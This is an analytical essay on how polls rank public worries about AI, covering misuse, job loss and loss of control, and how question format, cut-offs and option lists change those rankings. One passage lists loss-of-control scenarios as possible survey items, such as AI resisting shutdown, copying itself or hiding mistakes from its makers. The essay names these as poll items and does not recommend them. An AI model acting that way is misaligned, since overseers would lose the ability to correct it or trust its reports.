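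As with jobs, people seem to fear more for others than for themselves. In the Seismic survey, 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about their children forming a friendship with one. The survey predates the news coverage of Adam Raine, a boy who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest concern may have risen since. They also cite a 2024 survey by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, in which a quarter of young adults thought AI could replace real-life romance and 7% of single young adults were open to an AI partner.

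There is stronger evidence that dependence on AI ranks high. Anthropic's respondents put it second, behind job loss, so the top two worries on that list were both harms without intent. In Civiqs's results, dependence came slightly ahead of jobs and the economy, though the word "unsafe" in the question may have lowered the ranking of jobs.

### Beyond the United States

Nearly all of these rankings are American, and there is reason to doubt they hold elsewhere. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 summary from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling programme, which reported that over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively and more than 70% thought they improved productivity. But 84% wanted AI at work managed carefully to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent.

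Those answers don't show how people rank job loss against misuse. A positive view of AI at work evidently doesn't rule out worry about jobs either, since four of Seismic's five countries are European and 57% of its respondents were still concerned. But the answers make it less likely that job loss leads in Europe by the margin that Anthropic found in the United States.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index covering more than 30 countries, describes people in Southeast Asia as consistently the most optimistic about AI and those in North America and Europe as more sceptical. General optimism could lower every worry equally without changing their ranking, or it could lower worry about jobs in particular, if people expect AI to bring growth. Dreksler and colleagues warn against applying findings from North America and Europe to other regions.

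The Seismic figures also make the usual ranking of loss of control less certain. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of respondents in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about it, about the same as for relationships and jobs. Anthropic's 27% was for a much more extreme item, a rogue AI that destroys civilisation.

### The surveys side by side

Each rank in this table is from that survey's own list, so fourth of 16 and second of four aren't directly comparable. A dash means there is no comparable figure. Verasight's top item could mean either errors or deception, so the rank of misuse in that survey is uncertain.

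| Survey | Date | Country | Format | First-placed worry | Misuse | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civiqs | April to August 2025 | US | Open question | Misinformation and mistakes (21%) | 2nd (malicious use, 14%) | 5th (9%) | 3rd (lack of control and regulation, 12%) |
| Seismic, in Trippenbach and colleagues | June 2025 | US, UK, France, Germany, Poland | Share concerned about each | Relationships (60%), about level with loss of control | – | Just behind relationships (57%) | About level with relationships (around 60%) |
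| Ipsos for Reuters | August 2025 | US | Rating, 4 worries | Political chaos (77%) | 1st | 2nd (71%) | Separate question (67% agreed) |
| Verasight | September 2025 | US | Rating | Misinformation in AI output (86%) | Uncertain | 2nd (82%) | – |
| Travis M. | October 2025 | US | Rating, 16 worries | Misinformation, including deepfakes | 1st to 3rd | 4th | 6th, 7th and 13th (nearest items) |
| Anthropic | November to December 2025 | US | Rating, 20 harms | Job loss (64%) | 4th or lower (criminal use, surveillance) | 1st | Last (27%) |
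| JL Partners, in *America's AI Fears Exposed* | December 2025 to February 2026 | US | Top three concerns | AI-powered fraud (37%) | 1st | – | – |
| Poll in RealClearPolling | Published February 2026 | US | Choice of one | Higher electricity costs (29%) | – | Behind electricity costs and blackouts (21%) | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June to July 2026 | US | Rating of expected impact, 6 areas | Privacy and data security (69%) | 1st (privacy) | 3rd (58%) | – |

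## Rating every worry against choosing among them

Two pollsters could ask the same people about the same two worries and publish opposite rankings. The ranking depends on whether people rate each worry or choose between them. If they rate each one, it also depends on which answers the pollster counts.

### One hundred invented respondents

Suppose 100 people rate two worries, job loss and loss of control, on a scale of "not worried", "somewhat worried", "very worried" and "extremely worried". They then say which of the two worries them more.

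| People | Job loss | Loss of control | Which worries them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Somewhat worried | Extremely worried | Loss of control |
| 40 | Somewhat worried | Not worried | Job loss |
| 20 | Somewhat worried | Somewhat worried | Could be either |
| 10 | Not worried | Not worried | Neither |

A pollster could accurately rank either job loss or loss of control first, depending on which answers were counted. Counting everyone at least somewhat worried would put job loss ahead, 90% to 50%, while counting only the extremely worried would put loss of control ahead, 30% to 0%.

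Averages don't settle which worry ranks first, because the order can depend on an answer that nobody gave. If the four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, loss of control averages 1.1 and job loss 0.9. But nobody in the example answered "very worried". If the pollster had left that answer off the scale, "extremely worried" would have scored 2 points instead of 3, and the average for loss of control would have dropped to 0.8, below job loss.

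In the choice question, 40 people pick job loss, 30 pick loss of control and 10 say neither. The other 20 rated the two worries equally, so they have to choose by a slight leaning. Job loss wins by 50 to 40 if they split evenly, but loss of control wins by 46 to 44 if 16 of them lean towards it.

The choice result gives no hint that 30 of these people are extremely worried and that nobody else is more than somewhat worried.

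### Cut-offs in published polls

In real polls, the choice of cut-off often halves or doubles the headline figure. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. About 34% strongly agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities and another 35% somewhat agreed, so a headline writer could fairly use either 34% or 69%.

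The ranking can stay the same under a stricter cut-off. In the same poll, 29% strongly agreed and 34% somewhat agreed that AI would expose young people to harmful content online. Job loss led by about 6 points when all who agreed were counted, and by 5 points when only those who strongly agreed were counted. These are predictions about AI rather than worries, but the arithmetic is the same. A stricter cut-off reverses the order only if one item has more answers overall but the other has more strong ones, as in the August 2025 Ipsos poll, where more people were concerned about job loss than about AI companions, but more were very concerned about AI companions.

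Identical percentages can also reflect quite different levels of feeling. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. The total, 77%, matches Ipsos' figure for political chaos. Both totals combine the top two answers on a scale, but the second answer was "very" in the Fox News poll and only "somewhat" in Ipsos'. Anthropic's cut-off was looser than either, since it counted everyone above the bottom point.

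Support can look weaker than it is when people give a middle answer or none. In October 2023, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed people in nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body. According to CDEI's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, 40% of Germans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, the lowest share of the nine. But no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 47% of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed, or had no opinion.

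### Why ratings bunch together

Since people can rate every worry as serious, their answers may cluster at the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell which worries they consider most serious. Trippenbach and colleagues call this "top-box inflation".

In nearly all nine countries in the CDEI survey, more than half of respondents were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-designed biological weapons and humans losing control of AI. Because majorities worried about both misuse and loss of control, these ratings reveal little about which the public would rank first.

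AI Impacts, a research project that keeps a list of surveys about AI, describes an older American poll with a similar cluster. Four concerns were within 7 points of each other: privacy (74% of respondents were concerned), irresponsible use (72%), jobs (71%) and AI "becoming uncontrollable" (67%). Fewer were concerned about racial bias (47%) or gender bias (39%), so respondents weren't calling everything serious. The top four may have been close because people really did worry about them to a similar degree.

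The standard way to test whether the format created the bunching or recorded something real is to randomly assign some people to give ratings and others to give rankings. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick analysed such an experiment in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985), using a national American survey about the qualities people find desirable in a child, such as honesty and obedience. The two formats put the qualities in much the same order overall. This suggests that changing the format of an AI poll won't usually reverse the order of a long list of worries. The finding is less helpful for comparing two worries that are nearly level, such as autonomous weapons and ceding control to AI, which were next to each other in the middle of Travis M.'s list.

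The formats did differ in how the answers related to one another, partly because a person who ranks 16 worries has to use each rank once, so moving one worry up means moving another down. If the ranks of all the worries are about equally spread out, the average correlation between two of them has to be about −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of worries, whatever people think. For 16 worries, that is −0.07.

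Travis M.'s participants rated 16 worries, and the average correlation between the ratings was +0.48. If they had ranked the worries instead, that correlation would have disappeared, and an analyst might have concluded that people who worry more about one risk worry less about others. Ranking is therefore the wrong way to find out whether people who fear scams also tend to fear rogue AI.

Pollsters could combine the two formats by asking people to pick their biggest and smallest AI worries before rating the whole list. This would show which worry people put first and how strongly they felt. When John McCarty and L. J. Shrum did this with personal values in *The Measurement of Personal Values in Survey Research* (2000), the ratings were more spread out than when people simply rated everything.

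### How a choice enlarges a small difference

A choice question has the opposite fault, since a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. How large a lead can a slight preference produce? Assume that each person has a level of worry about each of two items and chooses the higher one, and that these levels follow a bell curve. The share of people choosing the first item is then

Φ(g / (s√(2(1 − r)))),

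where g is the gap between the two averages, s is the standard deviation of each item's scores (how much people differ), r is the correlation between the items, and Φ converts the result into a share of the bell curve.

Suppose the average ratings of two items differ by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the correlation between the ratings is 0.48, people choose the higher-rated item by 58% to 42%. If the correlation is 0.9, they choose it by 67% to 33%, even though the averages are the same. At the higher correlation, people differ mainly in how much they worry in general. Whether they worry a lot or a little, most rate the same item slightly higher, and each slight preference counts as a full vote for that item.

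If ratings of the two options had a correlation of 0.48 and the same standard deviation, an average gap of only about 0.3 points would produce the 52% to 33% lead for misuse in Quinnipiac's poll. This is an illustration, since Quinnipiac didn't ask anyone to rate the two options on such a scale.

In a MaxDiff survey, people see one small set of items after another and pick the strongest and weakest in each. Their answers show how far apart the items are relative to each other, but not how worried anyone is in absolute terms, because someone alarmed by every item could give exactly the same answers as someone alarmed by none.

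### The tie in the AP-NORC poll

Keeping AI under human control and protecting US workers tied as priorities for the US government in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults called each one extremely or very important, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated each priority this highly. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and covered 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points.

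People rated some items lower. About half thought it highly important to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer thought so about competing with China, according to the AP's account, published in Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). So the tie at the top isn't just the result of people answering "very important" to every item.

Despite the tie, people could still clearly prefer one priority if they had to choose. If 80% of adults rated each priority highly, at least 60% must have rated both highly. Suppose exactly 60% did, while 20% rated only workers highly and 20% rated only human control highly. If they then had to choose, the 60% would decide the result, and whichever priority they all chose would win 80 to 20. An overlap larger than 60% would allow an even bigger lead.

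The published figures also combine "extremely" and "very" important. Far more people might have answered "extremely" for one priority than for the other. If so, counting only the "extremely" answers would break the tie without asking people to choose between the two.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the AP that job loss, including his own, was his "No. 1 concern". He could picture a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway around the clock. He also brought up the *Terminator* films and said he had no way of controlling where AI was going. Someone like him could easily rate both priorities as extremely important, but would probably pick jobs if he had to choose.

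Other Americans seem to lean the same way when they have to choose. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy, reports that voters asked which worried them more leaned towards AI disrupting the economy over AI falling out of human control.

The two questions differ in more than format. AP-NORC asked all adults what the government should treat as important, while the think tank asked voters what worried them. "Disruption in the economy" is also broader than harm to workers, since it could include a stock market crash. The two results are compatible, but a proper test would put the same two items to the same sample in both formats.

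### The disputed fall from 67% to 36%

Confusion between formats may also explain a claim that has circulated among people who want AI safety campaigns to talk less about extinction. According to the claim, the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about loss of control almost halved in two years, from 67% to 36%. If true, this would be the sharpest change in any of these polls, at a time when Pew found general concern about AI almost unchanged.

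A November 2025 paper by Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, who both work at Seismic, and two outside colleagues describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%. It cites Seismic's June 2025 survey and the nine-country survey that Deltapoll ran for CDEI in October 2023. A figure of 36% from the 2025 survey could be consistent with this only if it came from a different question or a stricter cut-off.

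The source of the 67% is harder to trace. Seismic's fieldwork took place in a single month, so a starting figure from two years earlier must come from someone else's survey. The Seismic Foundation's July 2025 announcement of the results doesn't mention any fall. It does include a 67% figure, but that is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI (Trippenbach and colleagues give this as 69%).

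Other polls have produced 67% on questions about control, including the older American poll on AI Impacts' list and Ipsos' August 2025 question about uncontrollable consequences. Nothing connects either poll to the claim, and the Ipsos poll is too recent to be its source. Because 67% is a common result, a matching figure is very weak evidence that a poll is the source.

The 2023 survey is the most likely starting point, because it has the right date and Seismic's staff cite it. Even if the 67% comes from there, the comparison has serious problems. Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 people in each of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only four of these countries (France, Germany, the UK and the US) were among Seismic's five in 2025, so the overall average could differ between the two surveys even if nobody's opinion changed.

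The alleged fall of 31 points is too large to be sampling error. With samples of these sizes, a change of about 4 points within one country would be enough to rule out chance. If both surveys had asked the same question in the same country and counted the answers the same way, a 31-point fall would have been real.

But a difference in format could easily produce a gap of that size, as another British survey shows. In the 2023 results of CDEI's tracker, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, the top three risks people saw in AI were job loss (45%), a loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%), and humans losing control of AI (34%). Percentages that low for the top risks suggest that people picked a few from a list.

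In the same year, CDEI published a figure of 34% for loss of control, from what looks like a choice question, and figures above 50% in nearly all of nine countries, from a question about worry. Unless Britain was one of the exceptions, someone who treated the higher figure as the earlier one would have found a large drop in concern that never happened. The alleged fall to 36% could be the same kind of error, but that is only a plausible guess without the question wording behind both numbers.

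There is therefore no good evidence that concern about loss of control fell, but the evidence doesn't show that it held steady either. Both claims compare surveys of different countries, and two results of around 60% could hide a real rise or fall if the questions differed. It is safer to conclude that concern was widespread in both 2023 and 2025. To measure the change, a pollster would have to ask Deltapoll's 2023 question again in the four shared countries, with the same answer scale and cut-off.

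## How the list of options changes the order

A pollster can change the ranking by changing the list of options, even if the question's format stays the same. Splitting one worry into several, merging several into one, or leaving one out can move a worry up or down without anyone changing their mind. Answers to an open-ended question, which has no list, provide a comparison.

### Answers without a list

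In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults to rate the risks of AI for society, then asked the 57% who rated them high or very high for their main reason. Of this group, 27% wrote about weaker human abilities and connections, 18% about inaccurate information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, 11% about malicious use and only 9% about job loss (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

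Surveys with fixed lists of options have produced very different rankings. Job loss came first among Anthropic's 20 harms and close to the top in several other surveys. Worries about control outranked malicious use in Pew's answers, but Quinnipiac's respondents put misuse well ahead of AI agents.

Pew put the open-ended question to only a random half of its sample. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173 Science Topline* (2025), which prints the questions and the full results, lists 1,515 people in that half, 16% of whom gave no answer. Pew could also file one answer under several headings, so a person who wrote that AI would take jobs and make everyone lazy counted towards both.

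An open question records what comes to mind first, so a low figure doesn't mean that few people share the worry. In a rating question from the same survey, 82% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. That worry belongs to the most common category in the open answers, but only 27% of the people Pew asked gave an answer in that category. The 9% figure for job loss also doesn't show how many people worry about jobs.

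### How the sorting makes a list

Pew gave respondents no list of options and sorted their written answers into categories afterwards. Most of the main categories combine narrower groups.

| Main category | Share | Largest groups inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, laziness and thinking less (22%) |
| Inaccurate information | 18% | Hard to tell what is real, including deepfakes (11%); misinformation (6%); AI mistakes (3%) |
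| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over (9%); no control over AI (8%) |
| Malicious use | 11% | Not divided |
| Job loss | 9% | Not divided |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven (6%) |

The 17% for control is the figure most likely to mislead, because it includes worries about slow regulation. To illustrate it, Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He could have written the same about a technology that always did what people told it to. Only the 9% who wrote about AI taking over clearly feared AI acting for itself. That share is the same as for job loss and 2 points below malicious use, a gap small enough to be chance. Pew's answers are therefore weak evidence that Americans think of rogue AI before malicious use when they aren't given a list of options.

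Pew classified deepfakes as inaccurate information, although its example of malicious use is a man who feared that criminals would fake people's faces and voices. If Pew had moved the whole deepfake group into malicious use, that category would have risen from 11% to as much as 22%, depending on how many people mentioned both. At 22%, it would have ranked second.

Civiqs used narrower groups and counted malicious use (14%) separately from deepfakes and identity fraud (8%), so misinformation came first with 21%. Merging the two misuse groups would put misuse first with 22%. The line between them was unclear, since one person in each group wrote about scams. If the two groups about control were also merged, the top three concerns would be within 2 points of each other.

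### What comes to mind

Other questions in a survey may also affect the answers. In Pew's topline, the open question is printed after questions about telling AI-made pictures from real ones, people's control over AI in their own lives, and people losing the ability to do things for themselves. These subjects match the three most common reasons people gave. None of the AI questions printed before it mentions crime or jobs.

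The match could be a coincidence, or Pew may have asked about those subjects because it already knew people cared about them. Control over whether AI is used in one's own life is also very different from AI taking over the world. But a respondent who has just answered a question about losing abilities has that worry in mind when asked for a reason on the next screen. Pew could test for this effect by asking a random half of the sample the open question first.

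Which opinion people are asked to explain also matters. The other half of Pew's sample included 421 people who rated AI's benefits low, and Pew asked them why. Weaker abilities and connections again came first, at 32%, but only 7% mentioned control, the same as for malicious use and job loss. These were different people explaining a different opinion, so the drop from 17% doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Still, it makes it risky to treat answers to any one open question as the public's natural order of worries.

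For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked undergraduates for their biggest concerns about the technology's future, sorted the answers by hand, and got yet another order. Job loss was far ahead with 44 mentions, followed by overreliance (17), misinformation (16), misuse (13), inequality (11) and extinction (9). Students about to look for their first job have an obvious reason to think of jobs, and the survey also asked about their career plans. The extinction group again mixes misuse with loss of control, since its printed example describes AI systems that take over the world either because a human directs them to or of their own "volition".

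Dependence leads in Pew's open-ended answers, misinformation in Civiqs' and job loss in Harvard's. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that such answers do, on balance, reflect what matters to people. A worry that many people volunteer is therefore probably a real one. The exact order is much less certain, because it also depends on who answers, what they have just read and how someone sorts the answers.

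### A list that created its own winner

*Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), by Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, gave the classic proof that a list of options can create a ranking. Interviewers asked about 350 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. A random half answered in their own words. The interviewers read the other half a list of four problems, chosen because hardly anyone volunteered them, and told them they could name a different problem instead.

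| Problem | Own words | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1% | 32% |
| Pollution | 1% | 14% |
| Legalised abortion | 0% | 8% |
| The energy shortage | 0% | 6% |
| All four together | 2% | 60% |

The list was assigned at random, so the two halves can't have differed much in how they felt about schools. The margin of error on the 31-point difference is about 7 points. Most people apparently took the list as the range of suitable answers, even though the interviewer had invited other answers. Adding an "other" option therefore does little to fix a bad list.

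Schuman and Scott also found that an open question can mislead. When they asked people for the most important national or world event or change of the previous 50 years, about 1% volunteered the invention of the computer, but 30% chose it when it was on a list. People who hear the word "event" tend to think of wars and assassinations, so many who would have ranked the computer higher probably didn't think of it.

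A pollster could repeat the first experiment with AI by listing only plagiarism, low-quality AI content, romantic relationships with chatbots and the suffering of AI systems, and inviting people to name something else. One of the listed worries would very likely come first, and a newspaper could truthfully report it as the most common answer. The long lists that Anthropic and Clearer Thinking used are less prone to this fault because they leave out few of the common worries, but they have a weakness in how finely they divide each kind of worry.

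### Dividing a worry into parts

Suppose 40 of 100 people care most about misuse, 35 about job loss and 25 about loss of control. If a pollster offers those three options and allows one choice, misuse ranks first. A second pollster replaces misuse with fraud, deepfakes and surveillance. The same 40 people still care most about misuse, but their votes are now split among three options, so job loss ranks first.

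A third pollster uses the longer list and asks everyone to choose three options. The 40 people who worry most about misuse choose all three kinds of it. Everyone else chooses their own main worry and has two choices left. If misuse is their next biggest worry, they choose two kinds of misuse, and the three kinds take the top three places.

| Option | Choose one, misuse as one option | Choose one, misuse divided | Choose three, misuse divided |
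|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | – | – |
| Fraud | – | 16 | 80 |
| Deepfakes | – | 13 | 80 |
| Surveillance | – | 11 | 80 |
| Job loss | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The last column assumes that the other 60 people spread their spare choices evenly over the three kinds of misuse. Misuse wouldn't fall behind even if they avoided it as far as they could, because the list has only two other options and each of the 60 would still have to choose one kind of misuse. Job loss and loss of control would get 60 votes each, and the three kinds of misuse would average 60 as well. The result depends more on the assumption that the 40 people choose all three kinds of misuse. Someone who is frightened of voice-cloning scams may not care about surveillance, and could choose job loss instead.

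When people choose one worry, an analyst can recover the original total for misuse by adding its parts, since 16, 13 and 11 make 40. Adding doesn't work when people choose three, because the picks for misuse total 240 and count most people more than once. Counting each person who picked at least one kind of misuse gives 100, because nobody could choose three worries from the list without including misuse.

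When people rate each worry separately, splitting one worry into several items doesn't split its votes, but those items can take up several of the top places in the ranking. If Clearer Thinking's study had used a single item for misuse instead of separate ones for misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, job loss might have ranked second rather than fourth, even if people's opinions were the same.

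### Luce's rule and the two buses

Whether a divided worry loses its lead depends on how much its parts compete with each other. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for choices in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Each option a has a strength, v(a), and the probability that someone chooses it is

P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b),

where the sum covers every option b on the list, including a itself. If misuse, job loss and loss of control have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, their shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. Under this rule, the ratio between two options' shares depends only on their own strengths, so misuse beats job loss by 8 to 7 whatever else is on the list.

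A well-known counterexample to Luce's rule concerns a commuter who is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, so each option has a strength of 1 and a share of one half. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about the colour, so the blue bus also has a strength of 1, and the rule gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a third each. That raises the chance of taking a bus from a half to two-thirds, but a real commuter would still drive half the time and take each colour of bus a quarter of the time. The rule fails because it has the blue bus taking riders equally from the car and the red bus, when almost all of them would come from the red bus.

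A survey might list misuse twice, as "criminals using AI" and "bad actors using AI". Under Luce's rule, each version has the full strength of 40, so the strengths add up to 140. Each version then gets 29% and job loss gets 25%, so misuse stays first. But if people see the two versions as the same thing, each gets only 20%, which puts misuse behind both other worries, and job loss comes first with 35%.

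Real lists fall between those cases. Fraud and surveillance are both misuse, but a person can easily fear one without the other, so adding surveillance to a list would take some votes from fraud and some from job loss or loss of control. Nobody can work out the proportions from a table of results. MaxDiff surveys have the same problem, since the usual statistical model for them has the same form as Luce's rule. An analyst who uses that model to predict how people would choose from a longer or shorter list can make the same mistake as with the buses.

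### Naming the parts

Dividing a category can also make the whole of it seem bigger. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this effect, called unpacking, in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge a probability by the support, or weight of evidence, that comes to mind for each possibility. When a description names the parts of a category, it reminds people of cases they would have overlooked, or makes those cases easier to picture. In symbols, if a category A consists of the parts B and C, then

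s(A) ≤ s(B) + s(C),

where s is the support for each. In one of their experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly selected death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Both groups were judging the same deaths, but naming the parts raised the total by about a quarter.

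Unpacking therefore works against vote-splitting in a choose-one question. Suppose that naming fraud, deepfakes and surveillance raised the strength of misuse by a quarter, from 40 to 50, while job loss stayed at 35 and loss of control at 25. The total share for misuse would rise from 40% to about 45%. But if the three parts split that share equally, each would get only about 15%, and job loss would come first with 32%. For each part to match job loss, unpacking would have to multiply the strength of misuse by more than 2.6, far more than in the experiment on deaths.

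Tversky and Koehler studied judgements of probability, and unpacking may not affect worry to the same degree. Their idea is still relevant to lists of AI dangers because pollsters tend to unpack misuse more thoroughly than loss of control. Anthropic's survey listed criminal use, surveillance and terrorism separately, while its clearest item about loss of control was a rogue AI that destroys civilisation. A pollster could also unpack loss of control into AI that resists being switched off, copies itself to other computers, hides its mistakes from its makers or breaks into systems without being told to. Some of these might rank much higher than the destruction of civilisation, partly because they are easier to imagine.

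Clearer Thinking's test of short and long descriptions leaves the question open, because it didn't divide any worry into separately rated parts.

### Leaving worries out

Removing an option can change which of the others wins. If the same 100 people get a list without loss of control, the 25 who would have chosen it must choose between misuse, which has 40 votes, and job loss, which has 35. Job loss comes first if at least 16 of them choose it. Under Luce's rule this could never happen, because the ratio of misuse votes to job loss votes would stay at 8 to 7. But people who fear losing control of AI may well have more in common with one group than the other.

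Rating questions avoid this shift because people rate each worry separately instead of choosing between them. Ipsos' four percentages from August 2025 would probably have been much the same if the list had also included fraud. But fraud might have ranked above political chaos, which would have changed a headline about the public's top worry.

The poll that RealClearPolling described looks like an extreme case of leaving worries off the list. Electricity costs and blackouts outranked job loss, which 21% picked. RealClearPolling presented that 21% as people "most concerned about job loss as AI improves", but that reading would imply that Americans worry more about their electricity bills than about fraud, rogue AI or anything else AI might do.

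Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, trace the figures to a question about the drawbacks of building data centres, the large sites full of computers on which AI systems run. Public First asked it in a poll of 2,093 US adults for Politico from 16 to 19 January 2026. Besides electricity and jobs, the drawbacks Plautz and Marshall mention include noise, damage to the environment and the cost to taxpayers. None of these is misuse or loss of control, which is reasonable, since misuse such as deepfakes isn't a drawback of having a data centre nearby.

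The 21% therefore can't be compared with the 77% of voters who told Napolitan News Service that they were concerned about AI taking jobs, and the poll isn't evidence that job loss ranks below electricity among worries about AI. Job loss is also ambiguous as a drawback of data centres. Supporters of new sites gave job creation as one of their main reasons, so some respondents may have been thinking of building work and others of office workers whom AI might replace. Job loss was the leading drawback among people aged 18 to 24, at 30%.

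Many of the people who chose from that list knew little about data centres, whereas Schuman and Scott's respondents were familiar with schools. Roughly a quarter either didn't know what a data centre was or gave a wrong answer about its main function. The 15% who answered wrongly picked descriptions such as a factory that makes phones and computers, or a place where the public can play virtual-reality games. Someone who doesn't know what a data centre is can still choose "higher electricity bills" from a list, because it sounds plausible and people dislike higher bills.

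A concern can look dominant partly because others are missing from the comparison. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a Harvard analysis of how people's opinions of data centres relate to what they expect the sites to do. Expected electricity prices at first seemed closely linked to those opinions. When the researchers added pollution, jobs, growth and the community's quality of life, the estimated link fell by about half, and quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else they measured. These figures are statistical estimates of what goes with people's opinions, not counts of what they chose, and they can't prove that quality of life causes those opinions.

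### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied a list of AI worries, so the size of these effects for AI is unmeasured. Schuman and Scott's 31 points are a poor guide because they chose problems that almost nobody volunteered and left out the ones people usually named, whereas most lists of AI worries include several that people bring up unprompted. Splitting misuse into three items could have a smaller effect than that, or an effect in either direction, depending on whether people choose one item or several.

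A pollster could measure how the list changes the order by randomly splitting the sample of an ordinary survey in two. One half would choose from misuse, job loss and loss of control. The other half would see the same list, but with misuse divided into fraud, deepfakes and surveillance. With about 1,400 people in each half, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 35% to 30% in the share choosing job loss. Ipsos' 2025 sample of 4,446 was large enough for a third group of that size, which could have seen loss of control divided instead of misuse.

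The list itself would be open to dispute, since AI companies and campaigners have different reasons to want a worry near the top. Schuman recalls a similar dispute in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* (2012). A medical research society in Michigan wanted a survey on the use of animals from pounds in research. Schuman, who then ran the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, agreed on condition that an opponent of the practice helped to write the questions. The two sides settled most of the wording. For the two questions on which they couldn't agree, he tested each side's version on a random part of the sample. The wording made little difference on one question but clearly changed the result on the other.

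## Why misuse ranks higher: likelihood, severity and knowledge

Wording, question format and the list of options can all affect how worries rank, but they probably don't explain all of misuse's lead over loss of control. In Quinnipiac's head-to-head question, both options were about harm to humanity, and misuse still led by 19 points. Misuse seems to lead partly because people think it is more likely. There is only weak evidence for another common explanation, that people rank loss of control low because they know too little about it.

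### What "concern" can mean

Someone concerned about a danger may think it is likely, would be terrible, is coming soon or would affect them personally. Pollsters who ask about concern rarely find out which of these beliefs a person holds.

Suppose Maria and Tom both think a household like theirs has a 20% chance of losing $1,000 to an AI scam in the next ten years, and that there is a 1% chance an AI system will escape human control and kill everyone in the same period. When a pollster asks which danger worries them more, Maria chooses scams because she thinks about what is more likely, while Tom chooses loss of control because he thinks about the worst that could happen. The poll would record a disagreement about AI, even though they agree on the facts and learning more wouldn't change either answer.

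Maria may have answered accurately, because the pollster asked what worries her. Her answer would be wrong if the pollster had asked which danger has the larger expected harm. Scams would cost each household an average of $200 (20% of $1,000), and a 1% chance of death is worse than that for anyone who values their own life at more than $20,000, even before counting other people's lives.

The question's time frame could change Tom's answer. If he spread the 1% evenly over fifty years, a question about the next ten years would cover only a fifth of it, or 0.2%, and he might choose scams even though he was as worried about AI as before. A question about personal concern should, if anything, favour extinction, because it would kill everyone alive at the time, while a scam can't take much from a person with no savings. The exception is someone who expects to die of old age first.

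In a 2023 survey, AI researchers rated how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserved. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the ratings can't show whether the researchers thought a scenario was especially disastrous, especially likely or both.

### Likelihood and impact asked separately

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem by asking two questions about each danger. In October 2023 they showed 18 scenarios, one at a time and in random order, to 396 registered US voters and 118 AI experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents used one slider to rate how likely each scenario was within "a decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and another to rate how much it would affect society, from negligible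 to catastrophic.

Voters and experts both judged existential risks less likely but more damaging than other kinds. Voters generally rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did.

| Comparison | Difference in likelihood | Difference in impact |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risks against other kinds, both groups | −1.489 | +0.958 |
| Voters against experts, all risks | +0.306 | +0.649 |
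| Voters against experts, misuse relative to other risks | +0.319 | +0.595 |
| Voters against experts, existential risks | +0.656 | – |

These numbers are regression coefficients. A minus sign means a lower rating, and numbers further from zero mean larger differences. The paper describes a beta regression, which usually measures differences in log odds. If the coefficients are on that scale, people who gave other risks a 50% chance would have given an existential risk about 18%.

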